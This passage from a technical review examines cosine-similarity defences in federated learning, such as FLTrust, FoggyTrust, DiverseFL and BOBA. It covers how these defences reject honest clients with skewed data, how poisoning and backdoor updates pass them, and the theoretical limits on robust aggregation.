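A clean root dataset prevented reference capture but not backdoors. Malicious sites added a trigger to half of their attack flows and labelled those flows as normal. With τ = −0.3, the final detector classified every triggered attack as normal, as it did under FedAvg. The malicious updates were short and well aligned with the reference, so they passed.

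Tripling the malicious updates made the backdoor easier to stop. With tripling, the backdoor worked on 87% of triggered flows under the ordinary length limit, but on only 5% when the server shortened updates to the length of the reference. Without tripling, it worked on 99% when shortening was the only defense. Adding random noise and a limit on each parameter reduced this to 41%, 15% or 9%, depending on the amount of noise, but clean macro-F1 fell to 0.689, 0.680 or 0.615, respectively.

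### Which sites the server rejected

Aljumaily and colleagues also checked whether the server treated unusual sites worse. They ranked the sites by how much their class proportions differed from those of the root dataset, then compared the most typical third with the most unusual third. The table shows results with no attack. Every row except Multi-Krum uses a cosine threshold of −0.3.

| Rule | Honest updates rejected | Typical sites accepted | Unusual sites accepted |
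|---|---|---|---|
| Length limit 1.5 times the reference | 43.5% | 82.4% | 33.7% |
| Length limit 2.5 times | 9.2% | 95.8% | 86.0% |
| Length limit 3.5 times | 0.9% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 30.0% | 93.5% | 40.7% |

The cosine threshold was the same in the first three rows, so the tight length limit caused the unequal treatment. Multi-Krum also treated clients unequally, but because it discards three of the ten updates in every round, mostly from unusual sites.

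Aljumaily and colleagues did not check whether a cosine test at τ = 0 also rejects mainly unusual sites, though the geometry of label skew suggests that it would. This matters because an average rejection rate of 16.5% could mean that every site loses about one round in six, or that one or two of the ten sites are rejected in almost every round.

### More skew, more rejections

In *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, Shrestha and Joshi measured rejections of honest clients at two levels of label skew. They divided handwritten digits among 50 clients, a fifth of whom flipped labels, and selected ten clients in each of 100 rounds.

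Their server rejects an update if it does much worse than the others on the server's validation data, or if a score based on its length and its cosine similarity to the round's median update falls below 0.55. An update of ordinary length scores 0.55 when that cosine is 0.10.

With α = 0.5, the server rejected 9.7% of honest updates and 95.8% of malicious ones. With α = 0.1, which means greater skew, it rejected 23.1% of honest updates and 88.6% of malicious ones, so both kinds of error became more common. Shrestha and Joshi do not separate rejections by the cosine score from rejections by the validation test.

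With no attackers and α = 0.5, the server still rejected 10.1% of honest updates, but final accuracy was 98.5%, compared with 98.6% for FedAvg. With attackers and α = 0.1, accuracy was 95.3%, compared with 96.4% for a version that accepted every update but gave suspicious clients less weight. This 1.1-point difference is at most weak evidence that rejection reduced accuracy, because it is smaller than the variation between seeds and the two versions also averaged updates differently.

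### FLTrust with a biased root dataset

*FoggyTrust* (2026) argues that FLTrust may distrust honest clients because their data differ from the root dataset. Cao and colleagues tested a related problem by taking more and more of their 100 root examples from a single class. At a bias of 80%, for instance, the root dataset has about 80 examples from that class and two or three from each of the other nine classes. The table gives FLTrust's test errors.

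| Bias towards one class | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IID, no attack | 4% | 4% | 4% | 5% | 5% | 34% |
| MNIST, *q* = 0.5, no attack | 5% | 5% | 6% | 8% | 11% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 18% | 18% | 18% | 21% | 90% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, adaptive attack | 20% | 20% | 27% | 68% | 90% | 90% |

Without an attack, a root dataset bias of up to 40% raised the error by at most two percentage points on all six datasets. Beyond that, an unrepresentative root dataset could ruin the model even with no malicious clients. An error of 90% is no better than guessing. Skewed client data made the damage worse, as the two MNIST rows show. When there were attackers, the model failed at a lower bias.

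Rejected clients may not be the only cause of these failures. If all the root examples belong to one class, the model can fit them by always predicting that class. The server's update then shrinks almost to nothing. FLTrust rescales client updates to the length of the server's update, so training nearly stops even when clients pass the test.

Most clients may also have been rejected at moderate bias, even though error stayed low. Consider a client with *q* = 0.5 that doesn't specialise in the over-represented digit. At a bias of 40%, a random example from this client has only an 8.5% chance of being the same digit as a random example from the root dataset. When that chance is below 10%, the client's and server's updates to the output biases of an untrained model have a negative cosine. If the server compared only those updates, about nine clients in ten would initially fail. The other parameters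 may have kept most cosines positive, or the few accepted clients may have been enough to train the model, since they still held some examples of every digit.

### A test that rejected nobody

Perifanis and Pavlidis, by contrast, found no rejections of honest clients in their sketch-recognition experiments, which consisted of ten runs, each with 50 rounds and ten clients. FLTrust rejected none of the 3,100 honest updates, but it also rejected none of the 1,900 malicious ones.

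Honest clients still scored higher on average, at 0.38 to 0.43 across the runs, compared with 0.16 to 0.29 for malicious clients. The malicious share of the total weight fell from 34% under FedAvg to 18% with three backdoor attackers, and from 50% to 27% with five. Perifanis and Pavlidis report only group averages, so their results do not show whether a higher threshold would have separated individual honest clients from malicious ones.

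The settings differ in several ways from those of Aljumaily and colleagues.

| | Oilfield detector, τ = 0 | Sketch recognition, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|
| Honest updates rejected | 16.5% | None |
| Starting model | Untrained | Already 97.5% accurate |
| Parameters trained | All 2,319 | Last layer only, 12,810 of 970,762 |
| Root dataset | 1,500 flows, 45% from one class | 1,000 drawings, 100 per class |
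| Client data | α = 0.5 | α = 0.35, with 7 to 10 of the 10 classes at every client |
| Local training | 30 steps of gradient descent | One pass with Adam, which scales each parameter's step separately |
| Random seeds | 10 | 1 |

The balanced root dataset is probably an important difference, because the class-specific parts of its update mostly cancel out. The sketch clients also had less extreme class mixtures than a low α usually produces, because each held at least 20 drawings of each of its classes.

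The effect of the accurate starting model is harder to explain. Honest cosines should fall as training converges, and this model was close to convergence at the start, so its cosines should have been low. An accurate classifier may still be able to reduce its loss by becoming more confident in answers that are already right, which would add a similar component to every honest update and to the server's own. Perifanis and Pavlidis did not test this explanation or vary any of the differences separately.

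The root dataset came from the same distribution as the test data, which favours the defence. The results show that a cosine test with a threshold of zero need not reject honest clients with different data, but the experiment used only one division of the data and one seed.

### Who bears the cost

A client whose update the server rejects still receives the next global model but loses its influence on it. The model may then work poorly on the kinds of data that only this client holds, which would also affect other clients that later encounter such data.

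In the oilfield experiment, one site training alone recognised 73% of man-in-the-middle attacks, in which an intruder secretly relays messages between two machines. With FedAvg it recognised all of them. For password attacks, the share rose from 38% to 61%. These gains depend on updates from sites that have seen the attacks, so regularly rejecting those updates would lose much of the benefit of federated learning.

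In *Fairness in Federated Learning*, a review of 121 papers on fairness and bias in the field, Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025) warn that an honest client misclassified as an attacker may suffer damage to its reputation, be excluded from future tasks and lose payments. Rejection may also harm people other than those who run the client, such as a hospital's patients if the resulting model does not work well for them.

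Payment schemes can penalise unusual clients without rejecting them. *MURIM* (Madabushi, Wasif and Cho, 2025) calculates a client's contribution by multiplying the length of its update by *c*|*c*|, where *c* is the update's cosine with the global update. If two updates are equally long and have cosines of 0.8 and 0.2, the first contributes 16 times as much. A negative cosine gives a negative contribution.

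In MURIM, a client's contribution counts towards its payment and also affects a reliability score, which falls if the contribution is far outside the range of most clients' contributions in that round. An honest client with unusual data can therefore lose money twice. Yet MURIM gives extra weight to rare directions when the server combines the updates, so the same feature that makes a client's update more influential may also reduce its payment.

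The server removes clients whose reliability score falls below a threshold. Madabushi and colleagues tested this method with 90 honest clients and 10 that misreported their computing resources or privacy settings. With IID data, the server removed no honest clients. With non-IID data, at the strictest thresholds, it removed an average of 3.8 honest clients on handwritten digits, 3.7 on pictures of clothes and 10.0 on census income data. The reliability score also depends on how quickly clients respond, so cosine similarity may not explain all of these removals.

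The most lenient thresholds removed no honest clients but missed an average of between one and two dishonest ones. Taik and colleagues recommend weighing these two errors against each other, since excluding an honest client may do more harm than missing an attacker.

### Why average accuracy can hide the cost

Accuracy on pooled test data gives little weight to rare classes. Man-in-the-middle attacks make up about 0.5% of the flows that Aljumaily and colleagues sampled. If the detector stopped recognising them altogether, its overall accuracy would fall by only about half a percentage point.

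Macro-F1 is more sensitive, but it can still change little when performance on one class falls. Without an attack, the two thresholds differ by only 0.007, which is also the change that would result if the F1 score of a single class fell by about 0.1 and the other 14 stayed the same. Aljumaily and colleagues report how well the detector recognised each class at τ = −0.3, but not at τ = 0, so their results do not show whether the extra rejections harmed particular classes.

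Accuracy can be higher when the server removes more honest clients. In the MURIM tests on non-IID census data, accuracy was 56.3% at a threshold that removed no honest clients and 63.1% at one that removed 7.6 of them on average. Accuracy varied irregularly from one threshold to the next, so the removals may not have caused the improvement. Still, an experimenter who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the threshold that removed more honest clients.

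Simulated clients make the problem harder to see. Taik and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the papers they reviewed tested fairness methods on data from the field where the methods would be used. Most divided standard datasets among simulated clients, so the "minority" was a class of images rather than a group of people affected by the result. Measuring the harm from rejection requires recording how often the server rejects each client and how well the final model works on that client's data.

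## Poisoned updates that pass, and the limit for any test on updates

A poisoned update can pass a cosine test because the test constrains it along only one direction. This makes rejecting honest clients harder to justify.

### What a cosine leaves free

An update of length 1 whose cosine with the reference is *c* moves the model a distance *c* along the reference and √(1 − *c*²) at right angles to it. At *c* = 0.02, the sideways part is 99.98% as long as the whole update. For an honest client with a cosine of 0.4, it is 92% as long. In a model with a million parameters, the sideways part can point in any combination of the other 999,999 directions without changing the cosine. The test therefore limits how far an update can push the model against the reference but does not identify the client's intent.

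FLTrust gives poorly aligned updates little weight, which limits attackers whose updates barely pass but does little against those whose updates mostly agree with the reference. Suppose 80 honest clients have a cosine of 0.4, and 20 attackers all push the model in the same direction perpendicular to the reference. If the attackers' cosine is 0.02, together they move the model about 0.01 reference lengths in that direction per round. By agreeing more with the reference, they can raise this to at most about 0.22. A hard threshold of zero, with the same rescaling but equal weights, would allow about 0.20.

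The server computes a new reference in every round, starting from the model that the attackers have just moved. If the sideways movement made the model worse on the root examples, the next reference points partly against that movement. Attackers can therefore do lasting damage more easily by moving the model in directions that hardly affect its performance on the root examples, as backdoors do.

### Why backdoor updates align with honest ones

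A client that plants a backdoor trains mostly on ordinary examples. In Perifanis and Pavlidis's sketch-recognition experiments, each malicious client added the trigger to 20% of its drawings. If such a client takes one training step, its update is 0.8 times the average update from its clean drawings plus 0.2 times the average update from its triggered ones.

The root dataset contains no triggered drawings, so suppose the triggered part of the update is at right angles to both the reference and the clean part. If the triggered and clean averages are equally long, poisoning lowers the client's cosine by only 3%. If the triggered average is four times as long, the cosine falls by 29%.

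With three backdoor clients, Perifanis and Pavlidis measured average trust scores of 0.219 for malicious clients and 0.419 for honest ones. In this simple model, the triggered average would have to be six to seven times as long as the clean one to produce that gap. This is plausible because the model being trained already classified most clean drawings correctly, so these produced short gradients, while the triggered ones contradicted what it had learned. The comparison is rough because the clients trained for a full pass through their data.

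When all ten clients tried to plant a backdoor, FLTrust still gave their updates an average trust score of 0.25. The backdoor succeeded on 50% of drawings containing the trigger with FLTrust and 55% without it. When all ten clients relabelled circles as donuts, the average score was 0.23, and the final model misclassified 97.8% of circles with or without FLTrust. FLTrust only delayed this attack by a few rounds.

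With three malicious clients, FLTrust held the backdoor's success rate to 1.8%. With five, the rate rose from 3.0% in round 40 to 4.0% in round 50, when training ended, so the defence may have slowed the backdoor without stopping it. A similar backdoor succeeded completely in the oilfield experiment, where the server gave every accepted update equal weight.

Label flipping can pass for a similar reason. *FoggyTrust*, which applies trust scores within groups of ten clients, did not improve protection against label flipping on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The paper attributes this to wrong labels producing gradients that are plausible and consistent with one another. Attackers can also make up half or more of a small group by chance. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server divides the clients at random into ten groups of ten, the chance of this happening in at least one group is roughly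 one in four.

### FLTrust's own adaptive attack

Cao and colleagues designed an attack specifically against FLTrust. The attackers know the aggregation rule, the reference and every honest update. In each round, they look for updates that push the combined update as far as possible against the direction it would have taken without the attack. They define that direction by the sign of each parameter's change.

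FLTrust withstood this attack even with many malicious clients. Its test error stayed close to that of FedAvg without an attack when the malicious share was:

- over 60% on MNIST with IID data
- up to 60% on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10
- over 40% on MNIST with *q* = 0.5 and on the tissue images
- up to 40% on the phone-activity data

Trimmed mean, by comparison, had an error above 85% on MNIST with *q* = 0.5 when 40% of clients ran the attack designed against Krum. FLTrust can tolerate a malicious majority because its reference does not come from the clients. Tolerance was lowest on the activity data, the only data in these tests with real people as clients.

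These results show that FLTrust resisted one attack, which may not have been close to the strongest possible. The search for harmful updates started from the attack against trimmed mean and followed random directions to try to improve on it. With 20% of clients malicious, the resulting adaptive attack produced the same test error as the starting attack on all six datasets, to the nearest percentage point. The search achieved more when the root dataset was unbalanced. On MNIST with *q* = 0.5 and 80% of root examples from one digit, the starting attack gave an error of 16% and the adaptive attack 90%. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks on FLTrust may exist.

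### A stronger attack, and a conflicting result

Three years later, Fang and Gong, who had helped design FLTrust, worked with Xie on a stronger attack called PoisonedFL. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024), Xie, Fang and Gong observed that earlier attacks often changed direction between rounds, so their effects partly cancelled. PoisonedFL keeps its effect consistent throughout training. The attacker sees only the global models that every client receives, and doesn't know the defence or any honest client's data or updates.

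Xie and colleagues added 240 fake clients to 1,200 genuine ones, so one client in six was malicious. The table gives FLTrust's test error.

| Dataset | No attack | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.4% | 88.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 16.7% | 88.4% |
| Shopping records | 21.5% | 67.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.8% | 88.8% |

On MNIST, none of the seven older attacks in the comparison raised FLTrust's error above 12.6%, although five of them had access to every honest update.

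*XFED* reported a very different result with the same attack. With 20% fake clients, PoisonedFL lowered FLTrust's accuracy by at most 7.2 percentage points across eight settings, and no attack in the study lowered it by more than about 12 points.

The difference in data is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Most of the data in *XFED* were IID, but Xie and colleagues also distributed the shopping records evenly, and the attack still tripled the error on those records. Training length may matter more for an attack whose effect accumulates. *XFED* trained for about 250 rounds on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, while Xie and colleagues' MNIST runs lasted more than 2,000. Neither study tested this explanation.

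Long training could also weaken FLTrust through how it weights updates. The server divides by the sum of the trust scores, so only the ratios between them matter. If the honest clients' cosines fall as training converges, an attacker with a very small positive cosine gains influence without changing its update.

### What FLTrust's theorem guarantees

Cao and colleagues' theorem bounds the distance between the learned model and the best one for any number of malicious clients. It assumes that the clients' data and the root dataset are IID, that clients take one local step per round, and that the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere at no less than some minimum rate.

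If *D₀* is the initial distance from the best model and *Dₜ* the distance after *t* rounds, the theorem states that, with high probability,

*Dₜ* ≤ (1 − ρ)ᵗ *D₀* + 12αΔ₁/ρ,

where α is the learning rate. The quantity Δ₁ reflects the sampling error in a gradient computed from *n₀* root examples:

Δ₁ = σ₁ √(2/*n₀*) √(*d* ln 6 + ln(3/δ)).

Here *d* is the number of parameters, σ₁ measures the noise in the gradients, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. With a million parameters and 100 root examples, Δ₁ is about 189σ₁. Reducing it to σ₁ would take about 3.6 million root examples.

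The first term has a more serious problem. It shrinks over time only if 1 − ρ is below 1. Let μ be the smallest curvature of the loss and *H* the largest. The proof sets the learning rate to α = μ/(2*H*²), which gives

1 − ρ = √(1 − μ²/(4*H*²)) + μ/*H* + 24αΔ₂,

where Δ₂ is another sampling error and is never negative. The square root is less than 1, but only slightly, and adding μ/*H* always brings the total above 1. If μ/*H* = 0.1 and Δ₂ is ignored, 1 − ρ is about 1.10, and after 100 rounds the first term has grown by a factor of about 12,000. The theorem's condition for convergence can therefore never hold. Choosing another learning rate does not repair the argument, because the allowance it makes for malicious updates always outweighs the progress it credits to training.

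The proof also does not depend on the cosine test. Its limit on the combined update follows from the equal lengths and non-negative weights alone, so the same limit would hold for a server that rescaled all updates to the same length and averaged them without checking their directions.

A more modest guarantee follows directly from the FLTrust rule. Measured in reference lengths, the combined update moves the model along the reference by

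*k* = Σ *tᵢ*² / Σ *tᵢ*,

where *tᵢ* are the trust scores. This is at least the average score of the accepted clients. Suppose, as in the theorem, that the clients' and server's updates are single steps with a local learning rate of 1, and that the server uses the whole root dataset. A round then lowers the loss on the root examples whenever α is below 2*k*/*H*, however many clients are malicious and even if the loss has several minima. However, this covers only the loss on the root examples, so it gives no protection against backdoors or damage to classes that the root dataset lacks.

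### When attackers and honest clients send the same vectors

Without trusted data, no formula can tell an attacker's update from an honest client's if both would send the same vector. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) considers a client whose update looks "weird" beside the others. The update may come from an attacker, in which case the server should ignore it, or from an honest client with rare and valuable data.

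Karimireddy and colleagues showed this with an attack called mimic, in which every malicious client copies the update of one honest client. The copies pass any test that the original passes. A collusion test might flag them, but it would also penalise the honest client they copied. The attack gives that client's data too much influence and reduces the influence of everyone else's.

They tested it with 25 clients, five of them malicious, on handwritten digits.

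| Aggregation rule | Accuracy, IID data | Accuracy, non-IID data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% |
| Median of each parameter | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. With non-IID data, all three robust rules did worse than the plain average. Copies of one honest client's update made that client look more typical than it was, so the rules discounted the other clients. Copies of an honest update do little harm to an average, so most of the damage in this case came from the defences.

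Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that some error is unavoidable, however many rounds of training are run. If a share *s* of clients is malicious, and the mean squared distance of honest gradients from their average is up to ζ², then for any training method there are cases where the final loss exceeds the best possible by an amount proportional to *s*ζ².

### The breakdown point

A fixed limit ζ² is unrealistic for many problems, because disagreement between clients can grow without limit as the model moves away from a good solution. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore let the limit depend on the size of the average gradient. Let *hᵢ* be the gradient of honest client *i* and *h* the average over all honest clients. The clients satisfy (*G*, *B*)-gradient dissimilarity if, for every model,

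average of ‖*hᵢ* − *h*‖² ≤ *G*² + *B*²‖*h*‖².

*G* limits how much the clients may disagree when the average gradient is zero, as it is at the best model. *B* limits how much more they may disagree when the average gradient is large.

Allouah and colleagues proved that, when *G* is above zero, no training method that relies only on the clients can guarantee a limited error unless the malicious share is below

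1/(2 + *B*²).

This is the breakdown point. Below it, with *f* malicious clients among *n*, the worst-case loss still exceeds the best possible by at least *G*²/(8μ) times *f*/(*n* − (2 + *B*²)*f*). The table gives this last factor for two malicious shares. It also gives the cosine between two honest gradients in the earlier model, where each gradient has a shared part and an individual part, all at right angles, assuming many clients and a negligible *G*.

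| *B* | Cosine between honest clients | Breakdown point | Factor, 10% malicious | Factor, 15% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1/6 | 0.25 | 1.50 |

The differences in data between clients that cause a cosine test to reject honest ones also reduce the number of attackers that any rule without trusted data can be guaranteed to withstand.

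The proof constructs two situations that look identical to the server. For example, suppose ten clients train a model with one parameter, *w*, and up to three of them may be malicious. Three clients have a loss of (*w* − 10)²/2, which is lowest at *w* = 10. Three have a loss of *w*²/2, which is lowest at 0. The other four have a loss of *w*²/200, which is also lowest at 0 but rises 100 times more slowly as *w* moves away from it.

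If the three clients that strongly prefer 0 are attackers, the best model for the seven honest clients is about 9.9. If the three that prefer 10 are attackers, the best model for the honest clients is 0. The server receives the same ten gradients in both cases, so it must choose the same model. Choosing 5 would be wrong by about 5 in either case.

If the four clients' preference is even weaker, the two preferred values can be further apart without breaking the limits on honest disagreement. As that preference approaches zero, *B*² approaches 4/3 and the breakdown point approaches 30%, the malicious share in this example. The argument applies whether the server uses cosines, distances, medians or the clients' past records, because all of these depend on the same messages.

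The theorem concerns the worst case, so a method can work above the breakdown point on a particular dataset. But in one experiment, Allouah and colleagues found failures when well under half of the clients were malicious. Ten honest clients each held a single class of handwritten digits, and one to nine attackers sent reversed updates. Four robust rules, including Krum and trimmed mean, all failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious, even with an added step that averaged each update with its nearest neighbours.

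The unavoidable error disappears when *G* is zero, which means a single model suits every honest client perfectly. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that this is realistic for networks with enough parameters to fit all the data, and prove that training can then reach the best model if *B* is small enough relative to the number of attackers. In this case, honest gradients all shrink towards zero, which makes a large malicious update easier to notice.

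Cosine measurements can help show whether this condition holds. If *G* is zero, the average cosine between honest gradients and their mean, weighted by each gradient's length, is at least 1/√(1 + *B*²), which is 0.45 for *B* = 2. Cosines that fall towards zero late in training therefore suggest either that clients still disagree at the best model or that random noise from small batches dominates their gradients.

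### What a root dataset changes

A root dataset avoids the breakdown point by giving the server information that the attackers did not send. In the ten-client example, the server could use a representative sample of the honest clients' data to check whether the loss is lowest near 9.9 or at 0. It could then tell the two situations apart and choose correctly even if most clients were malicious.

In exchange, the server has to assume that its data represent the honest clients on the point where they disagree. Suppose its root examples resemble only the data of the four nearly indifferent clients. At *w* = 5, the gradient on those examples gives a very small step towards 0. FLTrust ignores the step's size, so it fully trusts the clients that prefer 0 and rejects the three that prefer 10, even when those three are honest.

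*XFED* also objects that a trusted root dataset conflicts with the principle that the server should not store client data. This objection does not apply if the server's operator hires people to create the examples, as Cao and colleagues suggest. But these examples are less likely to match real clients' data.

Even with a representative root dataset, a cosine test cannot distinguish updates that have the same cosine similarity to the dataset's reference update. If the reference is (1, 0), for example, updates of (4, 3) and (4, −3) both have a cosine of 0.8, so any threshold accepts both or rejects both, regardless of which one comes from an attacker.

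## Ways to allow for different client data

An honest update can fail a cosine test because the reference reflects a different mix of data from the client's. The server can replace the single reference with separate ones for each client, group of clients or class. It can also average updates in small random groups before testing them, which makes honest updates more alike. Some servers keep the single reference but also use other evidence.

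### A reference for each client

In *Secure and Fault Tolerant Decentralized Learning*, Prakash, Hashemi and colleagues (2020) propose DiverseFL, which compares each client with a sample of its own data:

1. Before training, each client gives the server a small sample of its data, with the same class proportions as its whole dataset. In the experiments the sample was 1% or 3%.
2. In each round, the server trains the global model on each client's sample, taking as many steps as the client does. The result is that client's guiding update.
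3. The server accepts the client's actual update if it has a positive inner product with the guiding update and is between 0.5 and 2 times as long.
4. The server averages the accepted updates with equal weights.

Under label skew, a client's update and its guiding update combine the same class directions in the same proportions, so they differ only by chance. A client whose data contains only 3s is no longer compared with a reference computed from all ten digits.

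Prakash and colleagues tested DiverseFL under very strong skew. They sorted each dataset by class and cut it into 23 equal pieces, one per client, so each client in the handwritten-digit dataset had images of only one or two digits. A 1% sample of a client's data was then about 26 images. In one test, five clients had wrong labels, and the global model learned only from the other 18. They plotted ten of the normal clients over 1,000 rounds, and the inner product between a client's update and its guiding update was never negative. Of three faulty clients, two had a positive inner product in only one round each, and the third in only three.

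On CIFAR-10, with five clients sending random noise, DiverseFL reached 80.8% accuracy, compared with 81.0% for a server that knew which clients were faulty. With 17 faulty clients, both reached only 28.5%. The six normal clients held about a quarter of the images, from only a few classes, and filtering cannot recover data that only the excluded clients have.

The method requires clients to hand over a sample of their raw data, which federated learning was meant to avoid. Prakash and colleagues keep the samples in a secure enclave, a protected area of the server's processor that even the server's administrator cannot read. They do not consider attacks that infer the enclave's contents from physical signals such as power consumption. The enclave must also compute a separate guiding update for every client. With samples of 1% of each client's data, one enclave could keep pace with 119 to 316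 clients, depending on the model, and with 3% samples, 38 to 105.

DiverseFL's main weakness is that it assumes clients may be faulty but not malicious. Prakash and colleagues have in mind hospitals that sign agreements and send clean samples, but whose hardware or software may later fail. A malicious client could poison its sample as well as its training data. If it relabels its 3s as 8s in both, the guiding update points towards the same error and the poisoned update passes.

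An attacker has considerable freedom even if its sample is clean. It chose the sample, so it can calculate its guiding update exactly. It can then send an update that is almost twice as long as the guiding update and has a cosine with it just above zero, and receive the same weight as an honest client.

### A reference for each group

A server that can sort clients into groups with similar data can avoid collecting data from them. *FoggyTrust* gives each group an intermediate server, called a fog node, with its own root dataset. The fog node runs FLTrust within the group. The central server then combines the group updates, in the simplest version by averaging them.

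The image experiments used the same kind of split as Cao and colleagues, with half of each client's examples from one class. The ten clients with the same main class formed a group, and each group had a root dataset with the same skew. A random example from a client and one from its group's root dataset have a 28% chance of sharing a class, compared with about 10% for a balanced root dataset. In an untrained model, the client's and the root dataset's updates to the output biases would therefore have a clearly positive cosine.

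The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20% of clients malicious.

| Attack | FLTrust | FoggyTrust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 54.0% |
| Label flipping | 52.8% | 50.0% |
| Designed against Krum | 32.1% | 48.4% |
| Designed against trimmed mean | 32.6% | 51.7% |
| Scaling | 50.4% | 52.1% |

Accuracy was 16 percentage points higher than FLTrust's under the attack designed against Krum and 19 points higher under the one designed against trimmed mean, relative gains of 51% and 59%. Replacing the central average with SCAFFOLD, which corrects for each group's bias towards its own data, raised accuracy by about one percentage point without an attack and by less than one under either attack.

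These gains are hard to attribute to grouping alone, because FoggyTrust also used ten times as much trusted data. FLTrust had 100 trusted examples, while each of FoggyTrust's ten groups had 100 of its own. When the experimenters instead divided one root dataset of 100 handwritten digits among the ten groups, FoggyTrust's accuracy without an attack fell from 96.3% to 78.8%. FLTrust reached 95.2% with the same 100 examples undivided. *FoggyTrust* attributes the drop to slower convergence.

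The FLTrust baseline was also unusually weak, and it lost 21 points of accuracy under attack. Cao and colleagues had reported about 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack and 80% under the worst one. *FoggyTrust* suggests that an undisclosed starting model or preprocessing step might explain the difference. Whatever the reason, a large improvement over this baseline may not carry over to one as strong as Cao and colleagues reported.

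The wildlife experiment came closer to a real deployment. It used photographs from automatic cameras in three places: the Karoo semi-desert and Kruger savanna in South Africa, and the Serengeti grassland in Tanzania. The clients were grouped by place, with ten in each group. Under the attack designed against trimmed mean, FLTrust's accuracy fell from 63.8% to 43.0%, and FoggyTrust's fell from 64.6% to 60.3%.

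Plain averaging did better than both when there was no attack, under label flipping, and under the attack on trimmed mean. The paper explains that photos differ greatly even within one place, depending on the weather, time of day and camera position, so each fog node's reference may still be unrepresentative. Training also lasted only 200 rounds, which may have been too few for the attacks to do much damage.

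Peng, Li and Ling help explain the label-flipping result in *Mean Aggregator Is More Robust than Robust Aggregators Under Label Poisoning Attacks*. They argue that robust rules are too conservative when attackers can only change labels. An attacker who trains normally on wrong labels sends an update of limited size, which may damage an average less than discarding honest updates would. This argument does not cover the attack on trimmed mean, because malicious clients in that attack choose their updates freely.

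Group references also require the server to know which group each client belongs to. In the image experiments, the experimenters knew each client's main class, but a real server would not. Grouping by location may work reasonably well for wildlife cameras, but two hospitals in one city may have very different patients. None of these experiments tested strong label skew, since every client in the image experiments held examples of all ten classes.

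### A reference for each class

If honest updates are mixtures of class directions, a server with a few labelled examples of every class can test whether an update is such a mixture without knowing which classes each client holds.

Suppose a model with two parameters distinguishes class A from class B. It is currently much worse at A, so A's class direction is long, (5, 1), while B's is (−1, 1). A balanced root dataset gives their average, (2, 1), as the reference. A client with 5% A and 95% B sends

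0.05 × (5, 1) + 0.95 × (−1, 1) = (−0.7, 1).

The update's cosine with the reference is −0.15, so a sign test rejects it even though the root dataset is perfectly balanced. In the earlier model of shared and class-specific parts, a perfectly balanced root dataset kept the test from rejecting any honest client, but only because all class directions had the same length in that model.

The update is still a mixture of the class directions with non-negative weights. All such mixtures form a cone, which here is the region between the rays through (5, 1) and (−1, 1). The table compares the cosine with the squared distance from an update to the nearest point in the cone, as a share of the update's squared length.

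| Update | Cosine with the reference | Unexplained share |
|---|---|---|
| Honest client, (−0.7, 1) | −0.15 | 0 |
| The same update reversed, (0.7, −1) | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Reference reversed, (−2, −1) | −1 | 0.90 |

The sign test rejects the honest update and accepts its exact opposite. A test based on the cone gets both right.

### BOBA

BOBA, which Bao and He published in 2024, was an early defence of this kind. If the server allows for *f* attackers among *n* clients, it proceeds as follows:

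1. It calculates the class directions from a few labelled examples of its own and finds the flat surface that passes through them. For ten classes this surface has nine dimensions.
2. It selects the *n* − *f* client updates closest to the surface, fits a new surface to them, and repeats until the selection settles.
3. It replaces each update with the nearest point on the surface.
4. It calculates the class shares that would produce that point. The shares must add up to 1, but they can come out negative.
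5. It rejects clients with any share below −0.5 and averages the rest. If too few pass, it keeps the *n* − *f* clients whose lowest shares are highest.

In the two-class example, the surface is the horizontal line through (5, 1) and (−1, 1), and BOBA correctly computes the honest client's shares as 5% and 95%. It moves the reversed update (0.7, −1) to (0.7, 1), which looks like an update from a client with 28% A and does little harm. The reversed reference becomes (−2, 1), with shares of −17% and 117%, and also passes. If the attacker makes the reversed reference ten times as long, its share of A becomes −317% and the server rejects it.

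The threshold is well below zero because the server estimates the class directions from few examples. An honest client with no examples of a class may therefore appear to have a slightly negative share of it.

Bao and He tested BOBA under strong skew, with most clients holding only a few classes. Besides accuracy, they reported the largest drop in any class's recall compared with plain averaging. Recall is the share of a class's examples that the model recognised. The table shows results from their 2022 preprint for handwritten digits without an attack.

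| Rule | Accuracy | Largest drop in recall, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 90.7% | – |
| Krum | 42.4% | 93.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 76.7% | 72.3 |
| Multi-Krum | 89.3% | 20.1 |
| Geometric median | 90.2% | 6.1 |
| BOBA | 90.5% | 4.5 |

Multi-Krum was only 1.4 points less accurate than plain averaging overall, but about 20 points less accurate on one of the digits. BOBA largely avoided this kind of harm to a minority, which average accuracy conceals.

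BOBA also withstood three attacks by 15 malicious clients alongside 100 honest ones. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under the worst attack was 68.2%, compared with 54.8% for Multi-Krum, the next best rule. The server held 20 images per class, and a model trained on those alone reached only 23.4%. Bao and He did not include FLTrust in the comparison.

Bao and He's theory requires that any *n* − 2*f* honest clients together represent all the class directions. This condition fails if *f* or fewer clients hold a class, because removing them removes that class's direction. The guarantee therefore does not cover the only hospital with cases of a rare disease, although that hospital may be the client that most needs protection from a cosine test.

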